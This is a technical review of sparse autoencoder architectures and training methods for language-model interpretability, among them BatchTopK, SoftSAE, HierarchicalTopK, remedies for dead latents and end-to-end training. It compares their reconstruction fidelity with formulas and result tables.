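$$f(x) = C_{\text{out}}\left[r\!\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{C_{\text{in}}}\right)\right]_+, \qquad r(t) = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{9} a_i t^i}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{8} |b_j|\,|t|^j}$$

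The brackets with a plus sign set negative values to zero. The denominator is never below 1, so r stays finite. The 10 coefficients in the numerator, 8 in the denominator and 2 scales add 20 parameters in total. All latents share them, whereas a JumpReLU SAE has one threshold per latent.

Yin and colleagues do not train these SAEs from scratch but upgrade existing ones in two steps:

1. **Copying the original SAE:** they keep its weights and set the rational function to imitate its activation function. For ReLU the copy is exact. For JumpReLU, they first rescale each latent's weights so that every threshold falls at the same point, which lets one shared function imitate all the jumps. The copies of JumpReLU and TopK SAEs come within 1–3% of the original's reconstruction error.
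2. **Fine-tuning:** they train all the weights and the rational function together on about 20 million tokens, while holding L0 at the original value. One run takes at most about 25 minutes on a consumer GPU.

Some of the gain could come from the extra training, so they repeated the procedure with the activation function frozen after the first step. These results are for Pythia-160m, with SAEs of 4,096 latents and MSE multiplied by 100:

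| Original SAE | L0 | MSE, original | MSE, fine-tuned with frozen function | MSE, fine-tuned with learned function |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

For the ReLU SAE, the learned function accounts for 93% of the improvement because it developed a smooth jump near zero during fine-tuning, much like the one built into JumpReLU. Thresholds had therefore already achieved most of this gain in 2024. At an L0 of about 40 or 80, the upgraded ReLU SAEs closed roughly 80% of the gap to TopK SAEs.

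SAEs that already had a threshold improved by only 2% to 5% in this test. Across 51 SAEs for Pythia-160m, the upgrade lowered the error in 47, left it unchanged in three and raised it very slightly in one. Some of the largest gains came at an L0 of several hundred, well above the 20 to 200 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for comparisons. On TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents, the MSE fell by 13.3% at an L0 of about 640 but by only 0.6% at an L0 of about 20.

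Yin and colleagues also proved that, at a given average L0, the lowest error a Rational SAE can reach is never higher than that of a ReLU SAE. This holds because r(t) = t is a rational function and reproduces ReLU exactly. The two errors could be equal, so the result doesn't guarantee an improvement.

For the other two methods they proved a strict gain under additional assumptions. If k is the average L0, some Rational SAE with the same decoder and width reduces the expected squared error by at least

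$$gk - \delta \;\;\text{(JumpReLU)}, \qquad gk - c\sqrt{k} - \delta \;\;\text{(TopK)}$$

where g is positive, c is not negative and δ can be as small as one likes. The extra term for TopK is the possible cost of replacing the k largest pre-activations with a common threshold.

One assumption, stability, limits how large active latents can be and how much a change in their values can affect the reconstruction. For TopK, it also limits how much the number of active latents can vary under the common threshold. The other assumption is that after the best uniform rescaling of the latents, some of the remaining error is predictable from their pre-activations. The result depends mainly on this second assumption, because a better-shaped activation function can correct predictable error. The theorem allows polynomials of any finite degree, not just the degrees 9 and 8 used in the experiments.

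The theorem guarantees a reduction in error that grows in proportion to k if g stays the same. In the experiments, the reduction grew as a share of the remaining error but stayed roughly constant in absolute terms. For JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of about 640, the reduction was zero at two of the three widths. These results don't contradict the theorem, since g depends on the SAE, but they suggest that thresholded SAEs leave little error that a shared activation function could correct.

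## BatchTopK and later methods that vary the number of latents by token

TopK lets researchers set L0 directly, and JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, December 2024) presented a method that does both. It fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens, as Gao and colleagues had suggested six months earlier, but lets the number for each token vary.

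### Selecting latents across a batch

For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n·k largest activations across the batch and sets the others to zero. The rest of the SAE, including the auxiliary loss for dead latents, is the same as with TopK.

Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens. Three latents respond to each token. Their decoder directions are orthogonal unit vectors, so dropping a latent adds the square of its activation to the error.

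| | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Second token | 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 1, 0.5 | 1 |
| Total squared error | | 3² + 0.2² = 9.04 | 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29 |
| Average L0 | | 2 | 2 |

TopK and BatchTopK both use four latents in total, but TopK drops an activation of 3 on the first token and keeps one of 0.5 on the second.

Keeping the largest activations gives the lowest possible total error when the directions are orthogonal. In a trained SAE the directions overlap, so keeping a smaller activation can sometimes reduce the error more. The selection rule therefore relies on the assumption that larger activations matter more for reconstruction. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, independently arrived at the same rule and named this assumption the "Monotonic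 Importance Heuristic".

The rule also favours tokens with large activations. BatchTopK removes the first token's error, which was 18% of the activation's squared length under TopK, but raises the second token's error from 3% to 22%. The total squared error falls because the second token's activation is much shorter than the first's.

Ayonrinde also tried the reverse constraint, Feature Choice, which fixes how many tokens in a batch each latent fires on. Latents differ widely in how often they fire, so the quotas follow a Zipf curve, roughly inversely proportional to a latent's frequency rank. Every latent has to fire in every batch, so none can die. On GPT-2 small, both of Ayonrinde's variants scored higher than TopK on loss recovered at equal sparsity, although the study did not sweep hyperparameters extensively.

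### Replacing the batch with a threshold

During training, whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. That would be awkward for anyone analysing a single text, so Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold after training. They record the smallest activation that survives in each of a number of batches, and average these values:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) \mid z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

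Here z_ij(X) is the activation of latent j on token i of batch X, after the selection. In the example above, the smallest activation kept is 1. If the smallest in a second batch were 0.8, θ would be the average of the two, 0.9. At inference, a latent fires whenever its activation is above θ, so the trained SAE is a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents share one threshold.

Gao and colleagues thought a threshold might help if the number of latents also varied during training. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) tested this at an L0 of 64 in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*. Switching from a fixed number of latents per token to a threshold lowered a TopK SAE's explained variance from 0.8577 to 0.8511 but raised a BatchTopK SAE's by 0.0013. The differences are small, but they are in the direction Gao and colleagues expected.

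With a threshold, L0 no longer exactly equals k. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and measured an L0 of 75.6 for a k of 80, and 302 for a k of 320. On embeddings from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, L0 was up to 9% above k, possibly because they trained those SAEs on one image collection and tested them on another.

The way researchers estimate the threshold also matters. *Cross-Layer TopK* includes a BatchTopK baseline for transcoders that cover all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. This baseline has a separate threshold for each latent, averaged over the batches in which that latent fired. Because latents fire in bursts, these are the batches in which the latent was most active, so its threshold is too high. L0 fell from 360 in training to 289 at inference, while FVU rose from 26.98% to 29.04%. By the paper's scaling law, the lower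 L0 would explain only about 0.8 of those 2.1 percentage points. The rest probably comes from which latents the thresholds cut off and from the switch to validation text. A single global threshold avoids this bias because some activation survives in every batch.

### BatchTopK against TopK and JumpReLU

Bussmann and colleagues compared the three methods on the residual streams of GPT-2 small (layer 8) and Gemma 2 2B (layer 12). They used k values of 16, 32 and 64 and trained every SAE on 1 billion tokens. The GPT-2 small SAEs had between 3,072 and 24,576 latents, and the Gemma SAEs had 16,384.

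BatchTopK had lower FVU and delta LM loss than TopK at every k tested on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2 small, it also beat JumpReLU on both measures at every k. On Gemma 2 2B, its FVU was lower than JumpReLU's at every k, but its delta LM loss was lower only at k = 16.

At 32 and 64 latents, BatchTopK had lower squared error than JumpReLU but degraded Gemma's predictions more. The two measures can disagree, as in Gao and colleagues' comparison of TopK and ReLU SAEs, because squared error doesn't measure how much later layers rely on what the reconstruction misses. Both methods train on squared error, so the training objective doesn't explain the disagreement here, and Bussmann and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

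The comparison with TopK is well matched because both methods use the same widths, tokens, learning rate and auxiliary loss. The comparison with JumpReLU is less certain. Bussmann and colleagues had to choose a penalty for each target L0, so the L0 values match only approximately. They also trained JumpReLU on an eighth of the 8 billion tokens that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used, so it may not have reached its best performance.

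Later results suggest that BatchTopK improves only slightly on TopK. In the Gemma experiments by Stępień and colleagues, both methods had an FVU of 0.118 at a k of 80, but BatchTopK used about 5% fewer latents. This corresponds to an FVU about 0.002 lower at equal L0. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, sharing one budget across layers lowered FVU from 27.64% to 27.07%, and also sharing it across tokens lowered FVU only to 26.98%, even before the switch to thresholds.

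With BatchTopK, Bussmann and colleagues found that some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few latents were the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. But using fewer latents on this marker cannot explain much of BatchTopK's gain. If every sequence of 128 tokens starts with one marker and k is 32, cutting the marker's latents from 32 to 1 frees only about a quarter of a latent for each of the other tokens.

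BatchTopK is still in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of how features last over several tokens, uses it to select latents in every SAE.

### Predicting the budget from the complexity of the text

In a BatchTopK SAE, the number of latents a token gets follows from the size of its activations. *AdaptiveK* adds a separate estimate of how many the token needs. GPT-4.1-mini rated 250,000 texts for complexity from 0 to 10, based on six aspects such as vocabulary and sentence structure. A linear probe then learned to predict the rating from the language model's activation at the last token of the text. On Pythia-70M, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings, and a small neural network did only slightly better (0.74).

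With the default settings, a predicted complexity of c gives a budget of

$$k(c) = 20 + \frac{300}{1 + e^{-6(c/10 - 0.5)}}$$

A text with a predicted complexity of 3.18 gets 95 latents, and one with 9.19 gets 298. The SAE keeps that many of its largest pre-activations. The probe stays frozen for the first 90% of SAE training, and then both train together.

The researchers compared AdaptiveK with seven other kinds of SAE, including TopK, BatchTopK and Gated but not JumpReLU. They reported that AdaptiveK had lower reconstruction error at equal sparsity and wrote that it "transcends traditional Pareto Frontier", their term for the sparsity–fidelity frontier.

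The SAEs had the same width (16,384 latents) and the same training data, but far too little of it. Because of the cost of the ratings, the researchers used only the last token of each text, leaving 250,000 activations, or about 15 per latent. At a batch size of 2,048, one pass over the data takes 122 training steps. The SAEs in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark trained on 500 million tokens, 2,000 times as many. The comparison therefore shows, at most, which method learns fastest from very little data.

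The fidelity figures support this reading. On Gemma 2 2B, an AdaptiveK SAE averaging 214 active latents had an FVU of about 0.26. The TopK SAEs that Stępień and colleagues trained on the same model, also with 16,384 latents, had an FVU of 0.096 with only 160 active. The two groups tested on different text, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

One AdaptiveK run on Gemma 2 2B took about 185 hours, compared with about 230 for each of the other methods. The researchers argue that the real saving is more than sixfold, because the other methods need a separate run for each of six sparsity levels. But an AdaptiveK SAE has only one average L0, so plotting its frontier also takes several runs.

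### Learning the budget by gradient descent

SoftSAE, first published in May 2026, uses a small network to predict a budget k̂ for each input, between zero and twice the target k, without complexity ratings. The network learns from the reconstruction error. Ordinary TopK selection would prevent this, because budgets of 2.3 and 2.4 select the same latents and so give the same error. Stępień and colleagues therefore train with a soft version of TopK, which gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weights add up to k̂. With a budget of 2.4, the two strongest latents might get weights near 1 and the third a weight near 0.4. A slightly larger budget then raises the third weight a little, and the error changes smoothly.

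A second term in the loss keeps the average budget near the target:

$$S = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\Big(1 + e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}] - k)}\Big)$$

The penalty is close to zero while the average is well below k, and grows in proportion to the excess once the average is well above k. Soft weights also let the SAE store information in latents with tiny but non-zero weights. Stępień and colleagues closed this loophole by freezing the budget predictor and switching to ordinary TopK selection with the predicted budget for the last 10,000 of roughly 146,000 training steps on Gemma 2 2B.

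These are their results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents in every SAE. Each cell gives the FVU, followed by the measured L0 in brackets:

| Target k | TopK | BatchTopK | SoftSAE |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.172 (20.0) | 0.169 (19.5) | 0.179 (18.0) |
| 40 | 0.143 (40.0) | 0.143 (38.3) | 0.154 (36.7) |
| 80 | 0.118 (80.0) | 0.118 (75.6) | 0.126 (74.4) |
| 160 | 0.096 (160.0) | 0.096 (150.6) | 0.109 (152.7) |
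| 320 | 0.073 (320.0) | 0.072 (302.3) | 0.080 (302.4) |

SoftSAE did worse than both older methods at every target. At a target of 160, it used 153 latents to reach an FVU that BatchTopK would reach with about 100, judging by interpolation. On CLIP embeddings, with 4,096 latents, the three methods performed almost equally well. Stępień and colleagues describe SoftSAE's reconstruction as competitive, without claiming a better frontier, and argue for the method mainly on the quality of its latents.

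The predicted budgets seem to increase with image complexity. Images with text or several objects got large budgets, and single birds on plain backgrounds got small ones. This makes the shortfall on Gemma more surprising. SoftSAE would become a TopK SAE if its predictor gave every token the same budget, so varying the budget should not have to make the SAE worse. The shortfall therefore more likely comes from the training procedure, perhaps from the switch between soft and hard selection.

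SoftSAE also takes longer to train, at about 6 hours on Gemma 2 2B compared with 2.5 for the baselines. The predictor's hidden layer is as wide as the dictionary, which adds another matrix as large as the encoder. The soft selection becomes a bottleneck for large dictionaries, such as those with 65,536 latents.

### Sparsemax attention

The SAE in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, published in April 2026, has no target for L0. It uses the attention mechanism of transformers, with the activation x as the query. The SAE compares x with a learned set of concept vectors, which also supply the directions for the reconstruction. In standard SAE terms, each latent's encoder row and decoder column are two linear transformations of the same concept vector.

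A function called sparsemax turns the comparison scores z into latent activations:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z)_i = \max(z_i - \tau, 0)$$

Each input has its own threshold τ, the value that makes the outputs add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, τ is 0.4 and the outputs are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the first score rises to 2, τ becomes 1 and only the first latent stays active, with an output of 1. An input with several similar scores therefore gets more latents than one with a single high score.

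Because the sum is fixed, a latent that is active alone always outputs 1, so the SAE cannot represent the same feature at different strengths without activating other latents.

The researchers trained SAEs of four widths on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using 1 billion tokens, and measured normalized MSE on held-out text from OpenWebText:

| Width | TopK | BatchTopK | Gated | JumpReLU | Sparsemax |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
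| 3,072 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| 6,144 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.092 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| 12,288 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.129 | 0.050 | 0.004 |
| 24,576 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.489 | 0.051 | 0.039 |

Sparsemax has the lowest error in every row, but the table doesn't show whether it improves the frontier because the researchers give no L0 for these SAEs. They fixed k at 32 for TopK and BatchTopK, while the sparsemax SAE could use any number of latents. An SAE with several hundred active latents could easily have a lower error than one with 32.

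The baselines also look badly trained. A wider dictionary should lower the error at a fixed k, but the TopK error quadruples between the first two widths and then falls below its starting point. The Gated error rises to 0.489, although Gao and colleagues found that Gated performed about as well as TopK on the same layer. The researchers did not retune the baselines. They took the settings from earlier papers, with one sparsity coefficient for all the methods that use a penalty.

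For images, sparsemax produced an average of 24 active latents. Retraining TopK and BatchTopK with a k of 24 instead of 32 improved most of their scores on a food classification task. Sparsemax may therefore be useful for choosing k, but this evidence comes from a single dataset.

### One dictionary for many budgets

The methods so far vary the number of latents from token to token around one average. A different approach is to train a single SAE that works at many values of k, so that a researcher can choose the sparsity afterwards. Multi-TopK did this with two values. HierarchicalTopK, from Balagansky and colleagues, uses every value up to a maximum K:

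$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2$$

The reconstruction x̂_j uses only the j latents with the largest activations. The strongest latent contributes to all K reconstructions and the weakest to only one, so training favours SAEs that put the most important information in the strongest latents.

Each of the K reconstructions is the previous one plus one more latent, so a running total gives them all in little extra time. A training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for TopK with equally optimised code. Using only every eighth value of j gave the same results.

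Balagansky and colleagues trained one such SAE with a K of 128 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared it with separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with k set to 32, 64 and 128, and with JumpReLU SAEs at several penalties. All had 65,536 latents and were trained on 1 billion tokens. The single SAE matched or beat all of them on FVU. Above 128 active latents, BatchTopK did better, probably because its training had included tokens with more than k active latents.

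Balagansky and colleagues' claim to a better frontier rests on the best-matched comparison of any since BatchTopK. It is still surprising that an SAE trained for 128 sparsity budgets at once does as well at each as one trained for that budget alone, because Multi-TopK had slightly higher error at its main k than ordinary TopK. Balagansky and colleagues list a single learning rate for all their SAEs, and tuning the rate for each baseline might reverse a small difference. They also report only FVU for fidelity, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU ranked in the opposite order on this same layer when Bussmann and colleagues measured delta LM loss. The practical gain is more certain, because one training run replaces several.

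Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a similar loss to 768-dimensional CLIP embeddings. They call their design a Matryoshka SAE, but it nests values of k, whereas the language-model SAEs of the same name nest portions of the dictionary. The loss sums the errors for seven values of k, from 64 to the full width of 6,144. One version weights the errors equally, and the other gives more weight to those for small k. At inference they drop the TopK step, so every latent with a positive pre-activation fires.

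They claim a new state-of-the-art frontier, with an FVU below 0.1 at 80% sparsity. Their "L0" is the share of latents that are zero, which hides how many are active. These figures are for SAEs with 6,144 latents, tested on ImageNet:

| SAE | Share of zeros | Active latents | FVU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 64.9% | 2,157 | 0.004 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 90.0% | 614 | 0.011 |
| Nested k, equal weights | 74.8% | 1,548 | 0.002 |
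| Nested k, more weight on small k | 82.9% | 1,051 | 0.007 |

Both nested SAEs use more active latents than the embedding's 768 entries. Since 768 independent directions can reconstruct any such embedding perfectly, a low error at this L0 is not impressive. When Zaigrajew and colleagues limited the SAEs to their few strongest latents, the nested SAE did slightly worse than a TopK SAE trained with k = 32.

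The TopK row also has a problem, because an SAE with a k of 256 cannot have 614 active latents. The most likely explanation is that the researchers dropped the TopK step here too. That would put the baseline at a disadvantage, since TopK SAEs reconstruct poorly when many more latents are active than during training. Zaigrajew and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, but they left out the usual remedies for dead latents, which left about 5% of the TopK SAEs' latents dead. They also did not test BatchTopK or JumpReLU.

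## Training methods that improved the curve without a new architecture

Dead latents are a much bigger problem in large SAEs for language models than in the CLIP study. Gao and colleagues noted that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were alive. In their own tests on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of latents died in SAEs with 2 million latents trained without countermeasures.

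An SAE with dead latents takes as much compute to train as any other SAE of the same width, but it reconstructs like a narrower one. Under the GPT-4 scaling law at k = 32, an SAE with 12 million latents has a reducible error about 18% higher than one with 34 million. The law may not hold for Claude, so this is only a rough estimate of how much dead latents worsen reconstruction.

The number of dead latents also depends on how long a latent must go without firing before researchers count it as dead. Gao and colleagues used a threshold of 10 million tokens, while other groups have used 2 million or 500,000. A latent that fires once in 5 million tokens would usually count as dead under the shorter thresholds but alive under the 10-million-token one.

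### Why latents die

An L1 penalty lowers a latent's activation whenever it fires, and a ReLU gives it no gradient when it doesn't. In February 2024, Anthropic re-examined the many latents in its 2023 SAEs that almost never fired, and hypothesized that they had never found a useful decoder direction. When such a latent fires, it adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training lowers its encoder weights until it hardly fires.

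### Resampling and ghost gradients

The 2023 remedy for dead latents was resampling, which periodically pauses training to give them new weights. These weights are chosen to help with activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. Resampling does nothing to revive dead latents between pauses.

Resampling disturbs L0 because many latents restart at once. If 20,000 latents restart and each fires on 0.1% of tokens, L0 jumps by 20, and the sparsity penalty takes time to bring it back down. Resampling also worked less well at scale. In January 2024, Anthropic reported that the share of dead latents grew with width, and that more than half the latents in very large SAEs could easily be dead despite resampling.

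The team proposed ghost gradients, which act on dead latents at every training step:

1. Compute the reconstruction and its error as usual.
2. Run the SAE again with only the dead latents, replacing ReLU with an exponential.
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the error vector.
4. Measure how badly this output predicts the error vector.
5. Rescale the result to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total.

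The exponential gives dead latents a gradient because its slope is never zero. At a pre-activation of −3, a ReLU has an output and slope of 0, while an exponential has an output and slope of about 0.05. Since the dead latents' output is smaller in magnitude than the error it should match, the gradient tends to raise their pre-activations until they fire again.

SAEs trained this way had few dead latents, often none. They performed at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the compute, but Anthropic argued that this still used less compute than training an SAE twice as wide and having more than half of its latents die.

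The evidence for ghost gradients soon weakened. In February, Anthropic found a bug that had applied them to every latent at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in the first experiments on larger ones. By March, after other changes and bug fixes, Anthropic no longer saw meaningful gains from several of its earlier suggestions and had changed its view of ghost gradients.

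### Weighting the penalty by decoder norm

Those other changes appeared in April 2024, in a recipe for the same ReLU architecture. Anthropic considered a new sparsity penalty the most important of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2$$

This stops the SAE from lowering its penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder columns, which the unit-length constraint used to prevent. In the earlier example, dividing an activation of 4 by 10 and making its column 10 times as long now leaves the penalty at 4λ. Decoder columns can therefore take any length during training, with no need to reset them or remove part of their gradient. Rescaling after training restores unit length without changing the SAE's output.

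The penalty still causes shrinkage because it grows with the length of the vector each latent adds to the reconstruction. Anthropic listed shrinkage among the unsolved problems.

The recipe also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and raised λ from zero over the first 5% of training. Raising λ gradually should help if latents die because the penalty acts before they find a useful direction. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, even without resampling or ghost gradients, and the team could train SAEs with several million latents. The 2023 setup had often produced many dead or nearly identical latents at large widths.

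It is hard to say how far this moved the frontier. On the MLP of a one-layer model, an SAE with 131,072 latents recovered 96.4% of the loss at an L0 of 39 and 91.4% at an L0 of 20. Anthropic's 2023 SAE of the same width recovered 94.5%, but there is no L0 for comparison. The team also hadn't tested every change separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

### The transposed start and AuxK

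Gao and colleagues independently had the idea of initializing the encoder to the transpose of the decoder. Each latent's encoder row and decoder column then start out pointing the same way, so when the latent fires, it adds a vector in the direction it detects. This is likely to reduce the error from the first training step. The two sets of weights can diverge later. On GPT-2 small, with 131,072 latents and k = 32, this initialization substantially lowered the MSE.

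Their second remedy, AuxK, resembles ghost gradients but is simpler. At each step, the SAE takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, usually 512 of them, and uses them to predict the error left by the live ones:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|e\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

Here ê is the dead latents' prediction and α is typically 1/32. The second term gives dead latents a gradient, which the ordinary loss does not provide. Because both terms share one pass through the encoder, AuxK adds about 10% to the compute.

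Most of the reduction in dead latents came from combining the two remedies. In the SAE with 16 million latents, 7% were still dead. That is about 1.1 million, far fewer than the 22 million dead latents in the Claude dictionary.

### Anthropic's 2025 recipe

In January 2025, Anthropic published another update, now for SAEs with JumpReLU thresholds. It has two further measures against dead latents:

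- **A cost for staying silent:** a latent that doesn't fire adds a very small cost, which pushes its pre-activation up towards the threshold. Most latents are silent on most tokens, so this push acts almost all the time and its coefficient has to be tiny (3 × 10⁻⁶).
- **A dense start:** the code sets each latent's encoder bias so that about 10,000 latents fire on every token at first. The sparsity penalty then rises from zero over the whole of training.

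The dense start is close in spirit to the gradual start in Llama Scope.

The update also brought back an idea that the team had dropped a year earlier, a penalty based on the hyperbolic tangent:

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \tanh\big(c\,f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2\big), \qquad c = 4$$

Near zero, the penalty rises steeply like an L1 penalty, but it soon levels off. A latent that adds a vector of length 1 already incurs 99.9% of the maximum, so shrinking it barely reduces the penalty.

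In tests in February 2024, a tanh penalty improved the frontier of L0 against loss recovered, often by a wide margin. However, the latents were much harder to interpret, which the team traced to latents that fired on a large share of tokens, some on more than 10%. Changing the penalty's two parameters didn't help. The 2025 update doesn't report whether the new recipe solved this problem or give any frontier figures.

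### Smaller choices

**Input normalisation.** Anthropic multiplies all activations by one constant, so that a given λ means the same thing for different language models. Gao and colleagues instead scaled every activation to length 1. Scaling to length 1 changes what the SAE learns, because in most layers of GPT-2 small the first token's activation is over ten times as long as the others. Without this scaling, an error of the same relative size on that token would add over 100 times as much to the MSE. MSE figures from groups that normalise differently are not directly comparable.

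**Shuffling.** Neighbouring tokens have related activations, so researchers usually store activations from many texts in a buffer and draw batches from it at random. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) cites the Gemma Scope team's finding that shuffling improves performance.

**Adam settings.** The parameter β₁ controls how much Adam relies on past gradients. Anthropic suggested changing it in February 2024, withdrew the advice in March and has since used the standard value of 0.9. Gao and colleagues saw no major benefit from tuning it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* uses a β₁ of zero. Practice still differs, probably because the choice matters little. Adam's ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero, needs more care. Gradients averaged over a large batch can be so small that an ordinary ε slows training,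 so Gao and colleagues set it to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰.

**Learning rate.** The largest learning rate at which training converged fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the SAE's width, so an SAE 16 times as wide needs about a quarter of the rate. The best rate for training to convergence was also about a quarter of the best rate for getting the lowest error from a fixed amount of compute. Comparing SAEs of different widths or compute budgets at a single learning rate can therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

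**Training tokens.** Anthropic's default in April 2024 was to train for 200,000 steps of up to 4,096 tokens each, or up to about 0.8 billion tokens. The Qwen3 SAEs of 2026 had about 9 billion tokens available for training, and OpenAI's largest SAE used 40 billion.

### Training on the language model's output

All these recipes still train the SAE to reconstruct activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained it to preserve the language model's predictions. At each step they splice in the reconstruction and compare the output probabilities ŷ with the original ones, y:

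$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The gradient flows back through the language model, whose weights stay fixed.

A reconstruction could produce the right predictions through unusual computations in the later layers. A second version discourages this by adding to the loss the squared error at every layer after the SAE.

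Braun and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with 46,080 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using about 410 million tokens. These are results for SAEs with similar L0. Each cell gives the delta LM loss, followed by L0 in brackets:

| Layer | Trained on reconstruction | End-to-end | End-to-end plus later layers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
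| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

At layer 6 and equal L0, both end-to-end versions raised the loss less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAEs did. To reach a delta LM loss of about 0.145, the ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents and the end-to-end one needed 28.

Reconstruction got much worse. In that pair, the ordinary SAE's outputs were on average 92% as long as the original activations, while the end-to-end SAE's were only 31% as long. Even if they pointed in the right direction, outputs that short would miss nearly half of an activation's squared length. This does little harm in GPT-2 small because the model normalises the residual stream at the input to each layer. The method therefore improves the frontier for delta LM loss but would do badly on FVU. Adding the later layers to the loss brought the length up to 56% and made reconstructions at those layers almost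 as good as the ordinary SAE's.

The plain end-to-end version is also much less consistent across random seeds than the other two kinds of SAE. Two training runs with different seeds learned quite different latents, which implies that many different dictionaries give nearly the same predictions.

Dead latents don't explain the end-to-end SAEs' advantage. The baseline, an L1-trained SAE without resampling, had only 26,000 live latents at layer 6, but the end-to-end SAEs had even fewer, 22,000 and 15,000. Compute doesn't explain the advantage either. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but doubling the baseline's training data or widening its dictionary by two thirds didn't noticeably improve its frontier.

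### A short fine-tune

Karvonen found that most of this gain doesn't require end-to-end training throughout. The SAE first learns from reconstruction alone. For the last 25 million tokens, the reconstruction loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}$$

Without adjustment, the two losses can differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000, so the code recalculates α for every batch to make the two terms equal. Their average then stays on the scale of the original MSE, so in SAEs with a sparsity penalty the old λ still has roughly the right weight.

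The fine-tune reduced the delta LM loss by 20% to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen compared it with full end-to-end training, using TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 500 million tokens in total. The fine-tune did as well or better at k = 40, 80 and 160 in about half the time. At k = 20 it did worse and had not converged. At k = 160, even training on MSE alone matched or slightly beat full end-to-end training, so the advantage of end-to-end training that Braun and colleagues found for ReLU SAEs doesn't hold at every sparsity level.

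The reduction in compute can be much larger than half. End-to-end training uses about four times as much language-model compute per token as ordinary training. It also has to run every layer, while ordinary training at a middle layer can stop halfway. Ordinary training can also reuse one set of activations for several SAEs. For six SAEs, end-to-end training can therefore use up to 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 times as much language-model compute.

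Keeping the MSE term protects the reconstruction. Fine-tuning on KL alone gave practically the same language-model loss but a significantly higher MSE.

A rank-2 change to the SAE's weights captured more than half of the gain from fine-tuning, and a small linear layer after the SAE captured about 60%. Adding such a layer to an already fine-tuned SAE brought almost no further gain. Karvonen concluded that SAEs trained on MSE share a simple, easily corrected error, which suggests that their delta LM loss partly measures a fault unrelated to dictionary quality.

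Better predictions did not reliably make the latents more useful. On SAEBench, the fine-tuned ReLU SAEs did better on tests such as finding a single latent that matches a known concept, but worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less, improving on some tests and getting worse on others. SAEs trained end-to-end from the start scored notably lower on several tests, perhaps because they could not use shuffled activations.

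### How much of the architecture gains came from training

New architectures often arrived with new training methods, so in a comparison with an older baseline, gains from the training can be mistaken for gains from the architecture. The first Gated SAEs, for example, were compared with plain SAEs that used resampling and unit-length columns, in the same month that Anthropic published a better recipe for plain SAEs. Some of the published twofold reduction in L0 may therefore come from an outdated baseline.

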